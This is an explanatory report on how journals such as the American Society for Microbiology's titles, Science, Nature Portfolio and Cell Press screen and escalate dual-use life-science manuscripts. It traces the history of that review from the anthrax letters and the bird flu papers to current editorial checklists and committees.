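# How journals review dual-use manuscripts, and how rarely they intervene

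## What journals look for, and why they became the last check

Some scientific journals check the papers they receive for information that could help someone cause serious harm. This security review mostly covers the life sciences, especially work on viruses, bacteria and toxins. It happens alongside ordinary peer review, in which outside scientists judge whether a paper is sound and worth publishing. A security review starts when an editor, a reviewer or software flags a manuscript as a possible security concern. The journal may then escalate the manuscript to a chief editor, an outside adviser or a committee for a judgement. Interventions, in which the journal requires a change, withholds the paper or rejects it on security grounds, are rare.

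### A bird flu paper with two reviews

A paper that the *Journal of Virology* published in April 2014 went through both kinds of review. Troy Sutton of the University of Maryland and colleagues had worked with H7N1, a type of bird flu with no reported human infections. They produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people, and that caused disease as severe as before. The researchers wanted to give early warning. Health authorities who knew which genetic changes to look for could prepare vaccines sooner and prioritize infected poultry flocks for culling. The same list of changes could also help someone trying to make such a virus.

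*Sequence Changes Associated with Respiratory Transmission of H7N1 Influenza Virus in Mammals* (Dermody, Sandri-Goldin and Shenk, 2014), an editorial published beside the paper, describes how the journal's reviewers assessed it. They judged its novelty, rigour and significance, as they would for any submission, and separately judged whether it was dual-use research of concern (DURC). Dual-use research is done for legitimate ends, but its results could also cause harm. DURC is the narrower class of life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat.

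Nobody settled whether the H7N1 paper was dual-use research of concern (DURC). CIDRAP News' *Experiments render H7N1 virus more contagious in ferrets* reports that the university's biosafety committee and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases both reviewed the work before submission. They agreed that it involved an agent and a type of experiment covered by US policy, but disagreed on whether the results met the definition of DURC. Neither advised against publication. Senior editors at the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the journal's publisher, then held a teleconference with National Institutes of Health officials, who presented the health department's views. The participants also failed to agree on whether the work was DURC, but they concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks, and ASM published the paper.

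David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the editors had the balance wrong. He told CIDRAP News that the work was clearly DURC and its benefits "minimal at best", because changes that arise in laboratory ferrets may not be the ones that arise in nature. He said the basic finding might be worth reporting, but without the exact mutations. The editors had cited as precautions the team's high-containment laboratory and its use of a virus that an existing drug could treat and for which there was an experimental vaccine. Relman replied that containment has no bearing on what happens once the information is out. He was right about containment, but the drug and the vaccine might also limit the harm from a deliberate release.

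Peer review and security review can conflict. A peer reviewer who finds a method too thinly described asks for more detail, but that detail is what worries security reviewers.

### From the anthrax letters to a test for editors

"Dual use" originally described technology with both civilian and military uses. Physicists had worried about the misuse of their work since the first nuclear weapons, but biologists had little precedent for such concerns (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018, *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*). States had outlawed biological weapons by treaty in 1972, and few people outside the security field thought of a biology paper as a hazard.

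Two events in 2001 changed this. Early that year, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people feared that a similar change might let smallpox get past its vaccine. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government still leaned towards publication, partly because another group might otherwise make a comparable change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the effect.

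Then, in October, weeks after the attacks of September 11, someone mailed anthrax spores to members of the US Congress and to news organisations, killing several people. Investigators later attributed the letters to a lone insider at a US government laboratory, so they are weak evidence that journal articles help outsiders make weapons. But the letters made bioterrorism a public concern, and scientists began to look at their own literature differently.

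Some authors asked ASM's journals to let them leave crucial details out of their papers. In response, the society's president, Ronald Atlas, asked the National Academy of Sciences to call publishers together (Defrancesco, *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny*). The meeting took place in Washington in January 2003, and a smaller group met the next day. In February, *Science*, *Nature*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and the ASM journals all printed the resulting *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003).

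Only about half of the statement's 32 signatories were serving editors, though people often describe them all as journal editors. The rest included government officials, research scientists and a librarian. One of the scientists, Ariella Rosengard, had been lead author on a 2002 smallpox paper that caused alarm.

The signatories agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, but admitted that they could not capture it "with lists or definitions". They left the judgment to editors, who may on occasion conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". In that case, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it. The statement also committed journals to publishing work in enough detail for others to reproduce it, though an editor who judges a paper too harmful may have to give up that detail.

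The test has two weaknesses. The first is that it gives editors no method for making the comparison. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected within months that editors had no guidelines to apply (Falkow (2003), in *“Statement on scientific publication and security” fails to provide necessary guidelines*). Fourteen years later a committee of the National Academies, in *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), still found no agreed guidelines for when a journal should modify or refuse a paper. The second weakness, as Imperiale and Casadevall point out, is that nobody can measure the value of a piece of research at the time, and estimates of its risk vary wildly depending on the assumptions used.

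### Seven kinds of experiment, and a definition

A more concrete guide came later in 2003. A National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, another signatory of the editors' statement, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, now usually called the Fink report. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserve a security review, which Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, sets out. They are experiments that would:

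- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The mousepox paper fits the first description, and the H7N1 paper fits the fourth. Every description concerns something an experimenter does to a microbe or toxin, or to the defences against it.

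Fink's committee wanted review to begin before the experiments did, because by the time authors submit a manuscript they have usually discussed the work with colleagues and shown early results at meetings. It intended review at publication to be "another layer of protection" rather than the main safeguard.

The report also led the US government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005 to advise it on dual-use research. Almost any result in biology could serve a harmful purpose somehow, so a rule for all dual-use research would have covered nearly the whole field. The board therefore created the category of dual-use research of concern (DURC). It covers research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment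 or materiel. The government's 2012 policy set a higher bar by requiring a "significant" threat with "broad potential consequences".

The definition is better at excluding papers than at identifying those that are of concern. Imperiale and Casadevall, both founding members of the board, credit it with keeping whole fields, such as cancer research, out of security review. For the remaining papers, they think "reasonably anticipated" is so subjective that it requires a risk assessment most scientists, reviewers and editors can't make. The H7N1 case supports their view, since two expert bodies applied the same definition to the same results and reached different conclusions.

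US policy made the task easier by adding lists. The 2012 and 2014 policies required oversight of seven categories of experiment with any of 15 agents, all from the select agents list, the government's list of regulated dangerous pathogens and toxins. These policies bound institutions that took federal money for life-science research, but not journals. The government's advice on communicating DURC was optional for editors, as the security scholar Elisa Harris testified to the National Academies committee (Harris 2016).

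### Why an editor cannot ask the board

Journal editors cannot send a hard case to the NSABB. The board is a federal advisory committee, so only the government can give it a task, and it can advise only the government. Its advice is also not binding. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that when the board reviewed two papers on the bird flu virus H5N1 at officials' request in 2011, it had no legal authority to control their publication.

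*H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), by a retired judge and former board member, describes how those two papers reached the board. Someone showed the manuscripts to the White House's national security staff, the staff passed their concerns to the health department, and the department asked the board for recommendations. A worried researcher could in principle start a similar chain. Carrie Wolinetz of the NIH told the National Academies committee that an email to her agency's science policy office might pass through internal and interagency groups and "potentially trigger" a review by the board. She expected this to be extremely rare, and between 2005 and 2012 the government asked the board to look at only six manuscripts.

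### Open or classified

Officials have few ways to stop a paper they dislike. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985, covers fundamental research, the kind whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It bars the government from restricting the conduct or reporting of such research, when federally funded, unless the work is classified or a statute provides otherwise. When the health department had a paper on the 1918 flu virus reviewed in 2005, Donald Kennedy, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote that officials deserved a hearing but could not block a paper for being "sensitive", because "no such category short of classification exists".

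Classification works poorly for a finished manuscript because, by then, a team has done the work in an ordinary university laboratory, often with foreign colleagues, and has talked about it. Imperiale and Casadevall call classification impractical for the H5N1 papers for this reason.

The main statutory exception is export control, which requires a licence before certain goods or technical information go abroad, but it fits the problem badly. Lawyers who advised the National Academies committee explained that the Commerce Department's rules exempt published information, so researchers can take results, however sensitive, outside those rules by releasing them to the public without restriction. Publishing a paper with specified details left out can have the reverse effect. The work may no longer count as fundamental research, and the authors may then need a licence to share the missing details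 with a foreign scientist, even one working in the United States. Harris was less worried about this than most researchers are. She argued that a licence requirement is not a ban and would at least provide an orderly legal process for deciding who may see the withheld details.

The Corson report, which led to the directive, described a grey area of research that was neither plainly open nor fit for classification and might need some restriction, including voluntary withholding by the researcher. Imperiale and Relman argued before the committee that some life-science work belongs in this area, and Imperiale suggested that temporarily slowing access to dangerous information could be better than releasing it at once. Other participants replied that it would be more effective to work out what is dangerous and build defences against it, particularly now that other countries fund and publish the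 same kinds of research.

NSDD-189 limits what the government may do, but an editor remains free to refuse a paper or ask for cuts. In practice, then, only the journal that receives an unclassified manuscript has the power to hold it back, and Ehrlich writes that editors are the arbiters "by default".

Few editors sought the role of last check or had prepared for it. Harris cited a 2011 survey of 127 editors, who served about 292 life-science journals; only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Nightingale, 2015) reports that editors at a 2008 international meeting were uncomfortable as the only gatekeepers and wanted someone to vet the work from its inception. Checks by funding agencies and universities, before research reaches a journal, have grown since then. But Harris saw a conflict of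 interest at every stage. Researchers need publications, members of a university committee may not want to make trouble for a colleague who could later review them, and agencies are reluctant to restrict work they have paid for. Editors have a conflict too, because they regard sharing results as a basic tenet of science.

In the same issue as the H7N1 paper, the editors who handled it and two colleagues proposed a federal board to assess DURC. They argued that only the government has the resources to judge threats properly. The board would be modelled on the committee that had advised on recombinant DNA research since the 1970s. Four years later, Imperiale and Casadevall reported that no such board existed.

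A refusal binds only the journal that issues it. The H7N1 editors noted that authors can take a rejected paper to another journal, which may handle it less carefully. Authors can also make the information public before any editor reads it by posting a preprint, a version that goes online before peer review.

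## The American Society for Microbiology journals: from keyword screen to committee

ASM's security review is the best documented of any publisher's. The society publishes about 15 journals, including the *Journal of Virology*. In older instructions to authors, ASM promised only that members of its Publications Board would evaluate "the rare manuscript" that raised concerns about misuse. By 2015 it had a formal process and a standing committee. The committee's five members, all senior editors, described the process that year in an editorial in *mBio*, another ASM journal. Nightingale replied in the same journal that other editors and publishers could learn from it. Gordon, Casini and colleagues examined the process again in *Biorisk Management Case Study* (2023), part of a Stanford University collection on how organisations manage biological risk.

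Software, ASM staff, the editor handling the paper and the peer reviewers can each flag a manuscript. These checks run in parallel, so one can flag a manuscript that another has passed. The journal then sends a flagged manuscript to its editor in chief and the chair of the society's Journals Board. If they share the concern, it goes to the ASM Responsible Publication Committee.

Two hypothetical manuscripts show what each check can catch. In the first, a laboratory studying how the plague bacterium responds to antibiotics reports mutations that make it resistant to a drug doctors use to treat plague. The bacterium is on the select agents list. In the second, a team studying how a farm-animal virus enters cells finds that a small change lets it infect human cells as well. The virus isn't on any list, and the title and abstract read like ordinary cell biology.

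### The automatic search

Software searches each submitted manuscript for keywords and phrases of concern, including every name on the select agents list, not only the 15 agents in the federal policies. A match flags the paper to staff for a closer look.

The keyword screen flags the plague manuscript. It would also flag a paper on a better test for plague or a new vaccine against it, so someone has to tell these apart. The animal virus manuscript passes unless it happens to contain one of the listed phrases.

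Adding more keywords, such as "gain of function", would be of limited help. Biologists use that phrase for any change that gives an organism or a gene a new ability. *Virology under the Microscope*, a defence of the field by Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues that ASM journals printed in January 2023, gives cancer treatments and drought-resistant crops as examples. A search for the phrase would produce many false alarms, because most papers that use it concern mutations in human disease and involve no microbe. It would also miss much of what editors want to find, because most papers that report giving a microbe a new ability to cause disease never use the phrase.

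In October 2023, ASM made a similar criticism of lists to the White House science office, which was revising federal rules for risky experiments. It said that lists are static, don't account for emerging pathogens and encourage "box-checking", and that it preferred an assessment of how and why researchers do the work. ASM's own keyword search has the weakness of a list, but the later steps in its review don't depend on one.

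### The staff questions and the editor's checklist

In the 2015 process, ASM staff also worked through a set of questions about the manuscript. Gordon and colleagues found a manual check of this kind still in use in 2023. The scientific editor who handles the paper has a set of questions too. ASM's *Editor Checklist*, which the society updated in July 2022, has eight under the heading of biosafety and biosecurity. The first is whether the manuscript focuses on a select agent. The other seven are whether the experiments in it:

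- make a pathogen more virulent;
- produce a pathogen that evades the immune response;
- produce resistance to a clinically useful antimicrobial drug;
- increase stability, transmissibility or dissemination;
- change the hosts or tissues that a pathogen can infect;
- generate or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct agent or toxin;
- make a host population more susceptible to infection.

These seven questions closely follow the categories of experiment in the federal policies, but ASM applies them to any organism. For the plague manuscript, the answer is yes to the first question and to the one on drug resistance. For the animal virus manuscript, the answer is yes to the question on hosts, so this is the first step that could reliably flag it.

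Whether screening catches the paper depends on how closely someone reads it. The result about human cells may take up a single figure in a long paper on something else. A staff member who reads only the abstract could miss it, and so could a busy editor who regards such tests as routine.

A paper can get a yes without being dangerous. ASM explained to the White House that vaccine researchers often have to make a virus more virulent in mice before they can test a vaccine, and that the result is not necessarily a threat to people. An editor would still have to answer yes to the question on virulence. The eight questions do not cover whether someone could directly misapply the results, which is the core of the DURC definition, so people later in the process have to judge that.

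The questions also omit escape from detection, which was on the Fink committee's list. Seven of the eight concern the results of experiments, so they fit poorly with a paper that contains none. According to Nightingale, an editor at the 2008 international meeting described two manuscripts that had raised concerns at her journal, one about defeating the usual tests for smallpox virus and one modelling airborne anthrax attacks. Probably only the question about select agents on ASM's checklist would pick up either paper. A modelling paper about an organism that isn't a select agent could get a "no" on all eight questions, which matters for papers on biological AI models.

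The checklist has an instruction to notify the editor in chief of suspected misconduct, but it has only links to further information beside the biosecurity questions. In its answers to common questions from editors of one journal, ASM tells them to bring all ethical concerns, including those that reviewers raise, to the editor in chief and staff, so an editor who considers a security worry an ethical concern would know where to send it.

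### The question to every reviewer

ASM then sends the paper to outside scientists for peer review and asks them to comment specifically on dual-use concerns. It does this for every paper, even if the earlier checks found no listed agent or keyword. Journals can also add checkboxes to their review forms for reporting such concerns, which the magazine Science Editor described as useful in its report on a meeting of the Council of Science Editors.

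Reviewers are the people most likely to notice the significance of the animal virus manuscript if the staff and the editor have missed it. They usually specialize in the organism or the technique, read the methods and figures closely, and know which results are new. They add less to the review of the plague manuscript because the journal has already flagged it, but they can say whether the resistance is surprising or something clinicians have seen for years.

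But few reviewers have any training in security. A virologist can tell whether a virus infects human cells better than before, but it is much harder to judge whether someone could use that result to cause harm, and what skills and equipment they would need. A reviewer who tests viruses on cells from different species every week may also see the result as routine and not comment on it.

Reviewers see only the papers that editors send them. If an editor rejects the animal virus manuscript before review as too minor for the journal, no reviewer answers the question, and the authors can submit it elsewhere without anyone having raised a concern.

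### The editor in chief and the chair of the Journals Board

When anyone in the process identifies a possible DURC issue, the manuscript and the concern go to the journal's editor in chief and the chair of the Journals Board, which oversaw the society's journals. They review the concern and refer the paper to the committee if they see a DURC issue. Otherwise, the paper continues towards publication as usual.

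This step keeps the committee's work manageable, because plague researchers publish regularly and five senior editors could not discuss every paper that names the bacterium. It also lets two people end a security review. Both would probably refer the plague manuscript to the committee, because it combines a listed agent with one of the listed types of experiment. Referral is less certain for the animal virus manuscript, which arrives with one reviewer's comment or one yes on a checklist. The two editors may reasonably decide that infecting cells in a dish is very different from infecting people.

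### The Responsible Publication Committee

In 2015 the committee consisted of Arturo Casadevall, Terence Dermody, Michael Imperiale, Rozanne Sandri-Goldin and Thomas Shenk. Casadevall was editor in chief of *mBio* and Sandri-Goldin of the *Journal of Virology*. Dermody, Sandri-Goldin and Shenk had written the editorial on the H7N1 bird flu paper the year before, and Shenk had signed the 2003 statement by journal editors and authors.

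As founding members of the NSABB, Casadevall and Imperiale had helped develop the definition they now applied. They had also reviewed manuscripts for the government, which hardly any journal editors have done. In 2023, Gordon and colleagues still described the committee as including current and former board members. Some committee members therefore know how the board reasons, but their membership does not formally link ASM to it.

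The committee can clear a paper, ask the authors for changes or advise against publication. As of early 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, journals have almost always published papers on more dangerous viruses in full. They usually ask the authors for more detail about biosafety and biosecurity, and often add an editorial on the scientific value of the work. The added detail can reassure readers that the team worked safely, but it doesn't limit what others could do with the results.

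The journal would probably publish the plague manuscript after a revision. The committee would ask whether other drugs still work against the resistant strain, whether the mutations were already known, and whether doctors need the information to choose a treatment. If the answers were reassuring, the authors would add a fuller account of their precautions before publication.

The animal virus is the harder case, partly because the manuscript may reach ASM without anyone having discussed its security risks. From September 2015, as Nightingale noted, institutions had to screen research proposals involving the 15 agents in federal policy. Plague is one of them, so a university committee would normally have considered the plague project before it began. The animal virus project required no such screening, and ASM's committee would discuss its risks only if a person had noticed the problem, since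 the automatic search would have found nothing.

The 2001 mousepox paper in the *Journal of Virology* is a real example of this gap, because it concerned a virus that is not on the select agents list. Today the question on immune evasion should flag the paper, but a search for listed agents would miss it unless the text mentioned a relative such as smallpox.

The five editors on the committee had doubts about the task. They had called for a federal board in 2014, so ASM's committee was partly a substitute for one they would have preferred the government to provide. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, added that the concept of dual use research of concern had failed to define clearly which research needed extra scrutiny.

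### What has changed since 2015

The main steps still appear to be in place. In 2023, Gordon and colleagues found that the process still included the automatic search, the manual questions, the editor in chief and the committee. Goodrum and colleagues described the same process in more general terms that year, with "multiple layers" of screening to flag a paper, which the editor in chief then discusses with other experts. ASM's *Step-by-Step Workflow* for one of its journals still directs editors to the 2022 checklist when they first evaluate a manuscript.

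Some of the people in these roles have changed. Felicia Goodrum and Stacey Schultz-Cherry took over the *Journal of Virology* in July 2022. When ASM announced their appointment, it listed Patrick Schloss as chair of the Journals Committee, its name for the body that oversees its journals. If the 2015 procedure still applies, whoever now holds that post sees escalated manuscripts alongside the editor in chief. Casadevall and Imperiale were still running *mBio* and *mSphere* in early 2023. ASM's guidance for editors does not name the current members of the Responsible Publication Committee, so an author cannot use it to find out who will judge a paper sent to that committee.

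In March 2025 ASM began moving its journals to a new submission platform, ChronosHub, which collects information from authors and passes the manuscript to the existing peer review system. ChronosHub says that it cut ASM's 38 submission questions to six sections, and that its AI takes some of the answers from the manuscript. The company does not say whether any of the 38 questions concerned biosecurity, or whether the new form includes one that does. If authors once had to declare biosecurity concerns and no longer do, ASM has lost information that its later checks cannot fully replace, because authors know best what is unusual in their own results.

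### Review by members of the same field

Keeping the decision in-house saves time, because five editors of the same society can confer as soon as a problem comes up, without waiting for an official to convene a panel. ASM told the White House that high-level federal review of proposed experiments should be feasible in 30 days, given enough resources, and warned that reviews lasting months could discourage valuable research. The editors also understand the science, so they can recognize when a frightening phrase describes a routine technique or when a paper with a dull title reports something new. A panel of security specialists would need microbiologists to explain this to them.

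The drawback is that the editors judge their own colleagues' work, in a field whose freedom they have publicly defended. All five members of the 2015 committee and Troy Sutton, lead author of the H7N1 paper, were among the more than 150 virologists who signed *Virology under the Microscope*. Goodrum and colleagues argued that the benefits of research on enhanced pathogens often far outweigh "theoretical risks". They wanted scientists with the relevant expertise to make the decisions, under congressional oversight. They also accepted that some experiments carry more risk than benefit, and that there must be ways to prevent such experiments. The signatures do not prove that the committee misjudged any paper, but someone who thinks virologists underrate the dangers of their work has little reason to trust a committee of signatories.

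ASM campaigns on the issue. In 2022, ASM reported, two of its leaders called it "misguided" to treat all gain-of-function research as worrisome, arguing that less than 1 percent of it relates to infectious disease and needs a higher level of review. That is a fair point about the breadth of the term, but the society has an interest in showing that existing checks are enough, and its journals operate one of them.

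Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules do not address this problem. ASM tells editors to step aside if, for example, they have collaborated with an author in the past three years or have a financial stake in the result. An editor can satisfy all of these rules and still share the authors' assumptions about which experiments are worth the risk.

One remedy would be to add outsiders to the committee. Biosafety committees at American universities already include members of the local community, and in its 2023 letter ASM recommended considering them as models for identifying research that needs extra review. ASM also said that reviewers should consider how the work could affect people not directly involved in it. The 2015 committee had five senior editors but no member from outside science to speak for those people. Adding a security analyst and a public health official would slow the committee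 a little, but it meets only to discuss the few papers that two senior editors have already found troubling.

In January ASM (2023) backed more uniform editorial policies across journals, and in October it offered its own process as a model for other publishers. But Science Editor reported that participants at the Council of Science Editors meeting agreed almost unanimously that one policy for all journals would be problematic. Other publishers could easily copy the search and the checklist, but not the committee, because a publisher that covers every science is unlikely to have five senior microbiologists among its own editors, let alone two who helped to found the NSABB.

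## Science, Nature Portfolio and Cell Press: editors who call in advisers

At *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, full-time professional editors choose the papers, whereas ASM's editors are working scientists. Microbiology is only a small part of what these three journals publish, so an editor who worries about a virology paper usually has to ask an outside adviser what the result means and who could misuse it. The outcome depends on whether anyone flags the paper and whom the editor asks.

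The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) publishes *Science* and several sister journals. Nature Portfolio, the group of journals around *Nature*, is part of Springer Nature, and Cell Press is part of Elsevier. A security policy can cover one journal or everything its owner publishes. The scope matters because authors often take a rejected paper to another journal at the same publisher.

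### What journals did in 2010, and what editors advised

Arturo Casadevall, who later sat on ASM's committee, co-chaired a working group that compared journals' security policies for the NSABB (2010). The group surveyed a selection of journals and called the results "anecdotal, not systematic". Most of these journals had their associate and senior editors screen submissions for dual-use potential, and brought in the managing editor and editor in chief if they had concerns. Some also asked authors or reviewers to assess the risk, and some called on outside experts. The group's early conclusions were that different approaches were working, journals had seen few instances of concern, and editors needed guidance.

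Science, Nature Portfolio and Cell Press were better prepared than most journals. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7 percent, or about 12, had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, according to *One Study, Two Paths*, an article in *Environmental Health Perspectives*. Editors with a policy were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may have been lower. In 2021 *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reported that journals with written policies were still a minority.

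In January 2011 the NSABB invited editors to a roundtable with officials from the health department, the NIH and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Three editors' associations also sent representatives, among them the Council of Science Editors, whose magazine, Science Editor, covered the discussion in *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research*. Participants judged a single policy for all journals problematic, but agreed that journals should train their editors to handle concerns, consult outside security experts when someone raises one, and help authors understand the problem afterwards.

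The policies they compared gave an editor four options after a security review:

- publish the paper as it is;
- remove the potentially harmful details and publish the rest;
- publish the paper with an editorial or commentary that puts it in context;
- reject it because the security risk is too high.

A commentary may help readers weigh the work, but it leaves every detail in print. The options did not include managed access, in which vetted applicants can obtain what the paper omits. Without it, an editor who cuts a method has nowhere to send a vaccine researcher who has a good reason to want it. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in 2026, recommends providing this access through secure platforms that record who has seen what. Fifteen years after the roundtable, it also recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies agree on criteria for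 when to omit or delay details of a method.

The editors found rejected papers harder to handle. The NSABB group had found no journal with a policy for manuscripts that raise a dual-use concern but fail on scientific merit. Many editors at the roundtable thought a journal should report its concerns to the authors' institution only if there was also fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. They preferred to decide case by case whether to warn another journal that might receive the paper.

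This caution is reasonable because authors submit unpublished work on the understanding that editors will keep it confidential. But it means that the next journal has to assess the manuscript from scratch, and that journal quite likely has no dual-use policy.

### Science: authors and reviewers raise the concern

In 2010 *Science* required authors and reviewers to alert its editors to any possible DURC. The editors could then seek an expert opinion before deciding what to do. Science Editor reported that, by the time of the roundtable, the journal asked authors to identify such work and told them it might consult security experts. Neither account mentions a standing panel or names an adviser, so the editors presumably chose experts to suit each paper.

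This arrangement makes the people who know the work best responsible for raising concerns. An editor could easily miss the result about human cells in the hypothetical farm-animal virus paper, but the authors know about it, and a reviewer who reads every figure should see it.

The weakness is that authors must recognise their own work as DURC and say so when they most want a journal to accept it. Some will not know the category exists. One editor who answered Resnik's survey had reviewed manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term, and there is little reason to expect authors to be better informed. Reviewers have no stake in acceptance, so their duty is more dependable, though scientists without security training are limited in what they can judge.

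AAAS applied the policy only to *Science*. If *Science* rejected a paper and its authors submitted it to another AAAS journal, the editors there did not have to follow the policy.

Changes in US rules have since altered the meaning of a declaration. In 2010 an author had only the NSABB's definition to go by. The lists in the 2012 and 2014 policies made the answer easier to look up. In 2026 the government replaced its earlier oversight frameworks with a single policy. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, the policy is based on the potential consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens, and it requires researchers, institutions and agencies to identify the riskiest work before the government funds it.

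A policy based on consequences could be an improvement for the farm-animal virus. Under the old policies, the authors could truthfully have told a journal that their project was not subject to federal oversight. Now their university might have to consider it. But the authors and the university have to predict what a project could lead to, which many scientists found hard under the original definition. A surprising result can also appear long after the funding decision, so the journal may be the first to assess it.

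The accounts of *Science*'s procedure date from 2010 and 2011. An author submitting a paper now should check the journal's current instructions, especially on whether the policy covers the sister journals.

### Nature Portfolio: from editors alone to a separate security review

The NSABB survey found that in 2010, editors at Nature Publishing Group, as the company was then called, did the dual-use review themselves and sought expert advice if they needed it. They did not ask authors or reviewers to identify dual-use potential. A reviewer could still volunteer a concern, but otherwise an editor had to notice the problem. The policy applied only to journals with "Nature" in the title, so it would not have covered *Scientific Reports*, a very large journal that the company launched in 2011.

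Authors fill in a reporting summary, which Nature Portfolio publishes with its life-science papers. The 2023 version has a section on dual-use research, where they must state whether misuse of the work could threaten public health, national security, crops, livestock or ecosystems, and whether the work involves any of the seven kinds of experiment in the Fink report. An author may still tick "no" too readily.

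The parent company, Springer Nature, has a more general policy, which it sets out for its Springer publications in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Palgrave's *Editorial Policies* open their section on the subject with the same words, although Palgrave publishes mainly in the humanities and social sciences. The *Nature* journals have their own editorial policies, so the company's wording does not automatically apply to them, but it shows what their owner considers a reasonable process.

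Springer Nature expects authors to know the dual-use concerns their work raises and to take steps to minimize misuse. It gives nuclear and chemical threats as examples alongside biosecurity, so its policy is broader than ASM's checklist. Where regulations exist, authors should disclose whether their study is subject to DURC consideration. If it is, the manuscript should name the authority that approved the work and give the reference number. Authors whose material could cause harm outside the laboratory should also describe how they contained it.

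A reference number is a better declaration than a general assurance because it is easy to check and hard to invent. For the hypothetical paper on drug-resistant plague, an American author working under the 2014 policy would have had an institutional review to report. The farm-animal virus paper would have had nothing to disclose, and neither would a paper on any experiment in a country without such rules. The number is also evidence only that someone approved the project, not that anyone considered whether to publish the results.

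If Springer Nature thinks a concern may arise, it can take expert advice and require a separate peer review "specifically to assess the dual use risk". One editor in Resnik's survey apparently assumed that a dual-use policy would mean running two different methods of peer review, and objected to this. Springer Nature's policy now allows something similar for the few papers that need it.

Separating the two reviews lets a security reviewer concentrate on what an attacker could do, which few ordinary reviewers are trained to judge. The peer reviewer can ask for a fuller method without having to decide whether it would be dangerous, and the editor can then weigh the two reports against each other.

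The drawback is that the security review begins only after someone has flagged the paper. Springer Nature's policy doesn't include a question like the one ASM asks every reviewer. It relies instead on the author to disclose a concern or the editor to notice one, and both are least reliable when no regulation covers the result. A publisher could combine the approaches with little extra effort by asking all reviewers one question and sending the few worrying papers to a specialist.

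The policy also does not specify which editor decides that a paper needs a security review, who the experts are, or whether authors can see and answer the experts' report. Keeping advisers' names confidential may protect them from pressure, and a fixed list could not cover every field. But it also prevents authors from judging whether an adviser understands their work, and outsiders from judging whether the adviser is independent of it. By contrast, ASM's critics could look up who sat on its committee in 2015.

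Springer Nature refuses to publish work when the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit. It can also correct, retract or remove published work, but these are weak remedies for a security problem. Publishers normally leave a retracted paper readable, with a notice attached, because retraction is meant to warn people not to rely on it. Removing the text goes further, but readers will have kept copies. The policy does not list redaction or managed access, though an editor could presumably ask for either as a condition of publication.

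The policy's standard for refusing a paper is not entirely clear. Its opening requires the benefit of publishing to outweigh any risks. Under a later passage, the publisher declines papers whose risks outweigh the benefits. These rules differ only when nobody can tell which is greater. The first then favours holding the paper back, while the second favours publishing it. Such cases would be common if Imperiale and Casadevall are right about how hard risks and benefits are to estimate.

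The end of the policy suggests that Springer Nature would resolve the doubt in favor of publication. The publisher recognizes the widespread view that openness helps society to notice threats and defend against them, and it expects risks to outweigh benefits "only very rarely" for a paper that is otherwise fit to publish. This expectation covers only papers that the journal already wants, because a dangerous paper that fails ordinary peer review never reaches the comparison of risks and benefits.

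The publisher's expectation that it will almost never refuse a paper over security concerns is reasonable, since most biology is harmless and most worrying results have a use in medicine or public health. But stating this expectation may also influence decisions, because editors know about it and the scientists they ask for advice can read it. The expectation would be easier to defend if the publisher also reported how many papers it had sent for security review and what the reviewers advised. Readers could then tell whether refusals are rare because the papers were safe or because few were checked.

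### Cell Press: little in public from its owner

Elsevier publishes little about security review. Its guidelines for journals, *Publishing ethics*, describe the duties of publishers, editors, reviewers and authors in some detail, including rules on citations and on disputed borders in maps, but do not mention dual-use research or biosecurity.

Authors must identify any chemicals, procedures or equipment with unusual hazards. This helps scientists repeat the work safely, but it does not require authors to consider whether somebody could misuse the results. The guidelines also require enough detail for others to replicate the work, with no exception for dangerous methods. An author could satisfy both rules in the plague paper by describing the containment laboratory and listing every mutation that makes the bacterium resistant.

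Elsevier asks reviewers to watch for ethical issues and bring them to the editor. A reviewer who considers possible misuse an ethical issue could raise it this way, as ASM's editors can, but Elsevier's example is overlap with another published paper. The instruction is unlikely to make reviewers think about security if they have never done so before.

The editor of each journal is solely responsible for deciding what to publish, and may confer with other editors, reviewers or the officers of a scientific society. Editors should also seek additional opinions where necessary, so a *Cell* editor could ask a security specialist to review a paper, though the guidelines don't require this or specify who that might be. They provide for a transparent way to appeal editorial decisions, which would matter to an author whose paper an editor rejected on security grounds.

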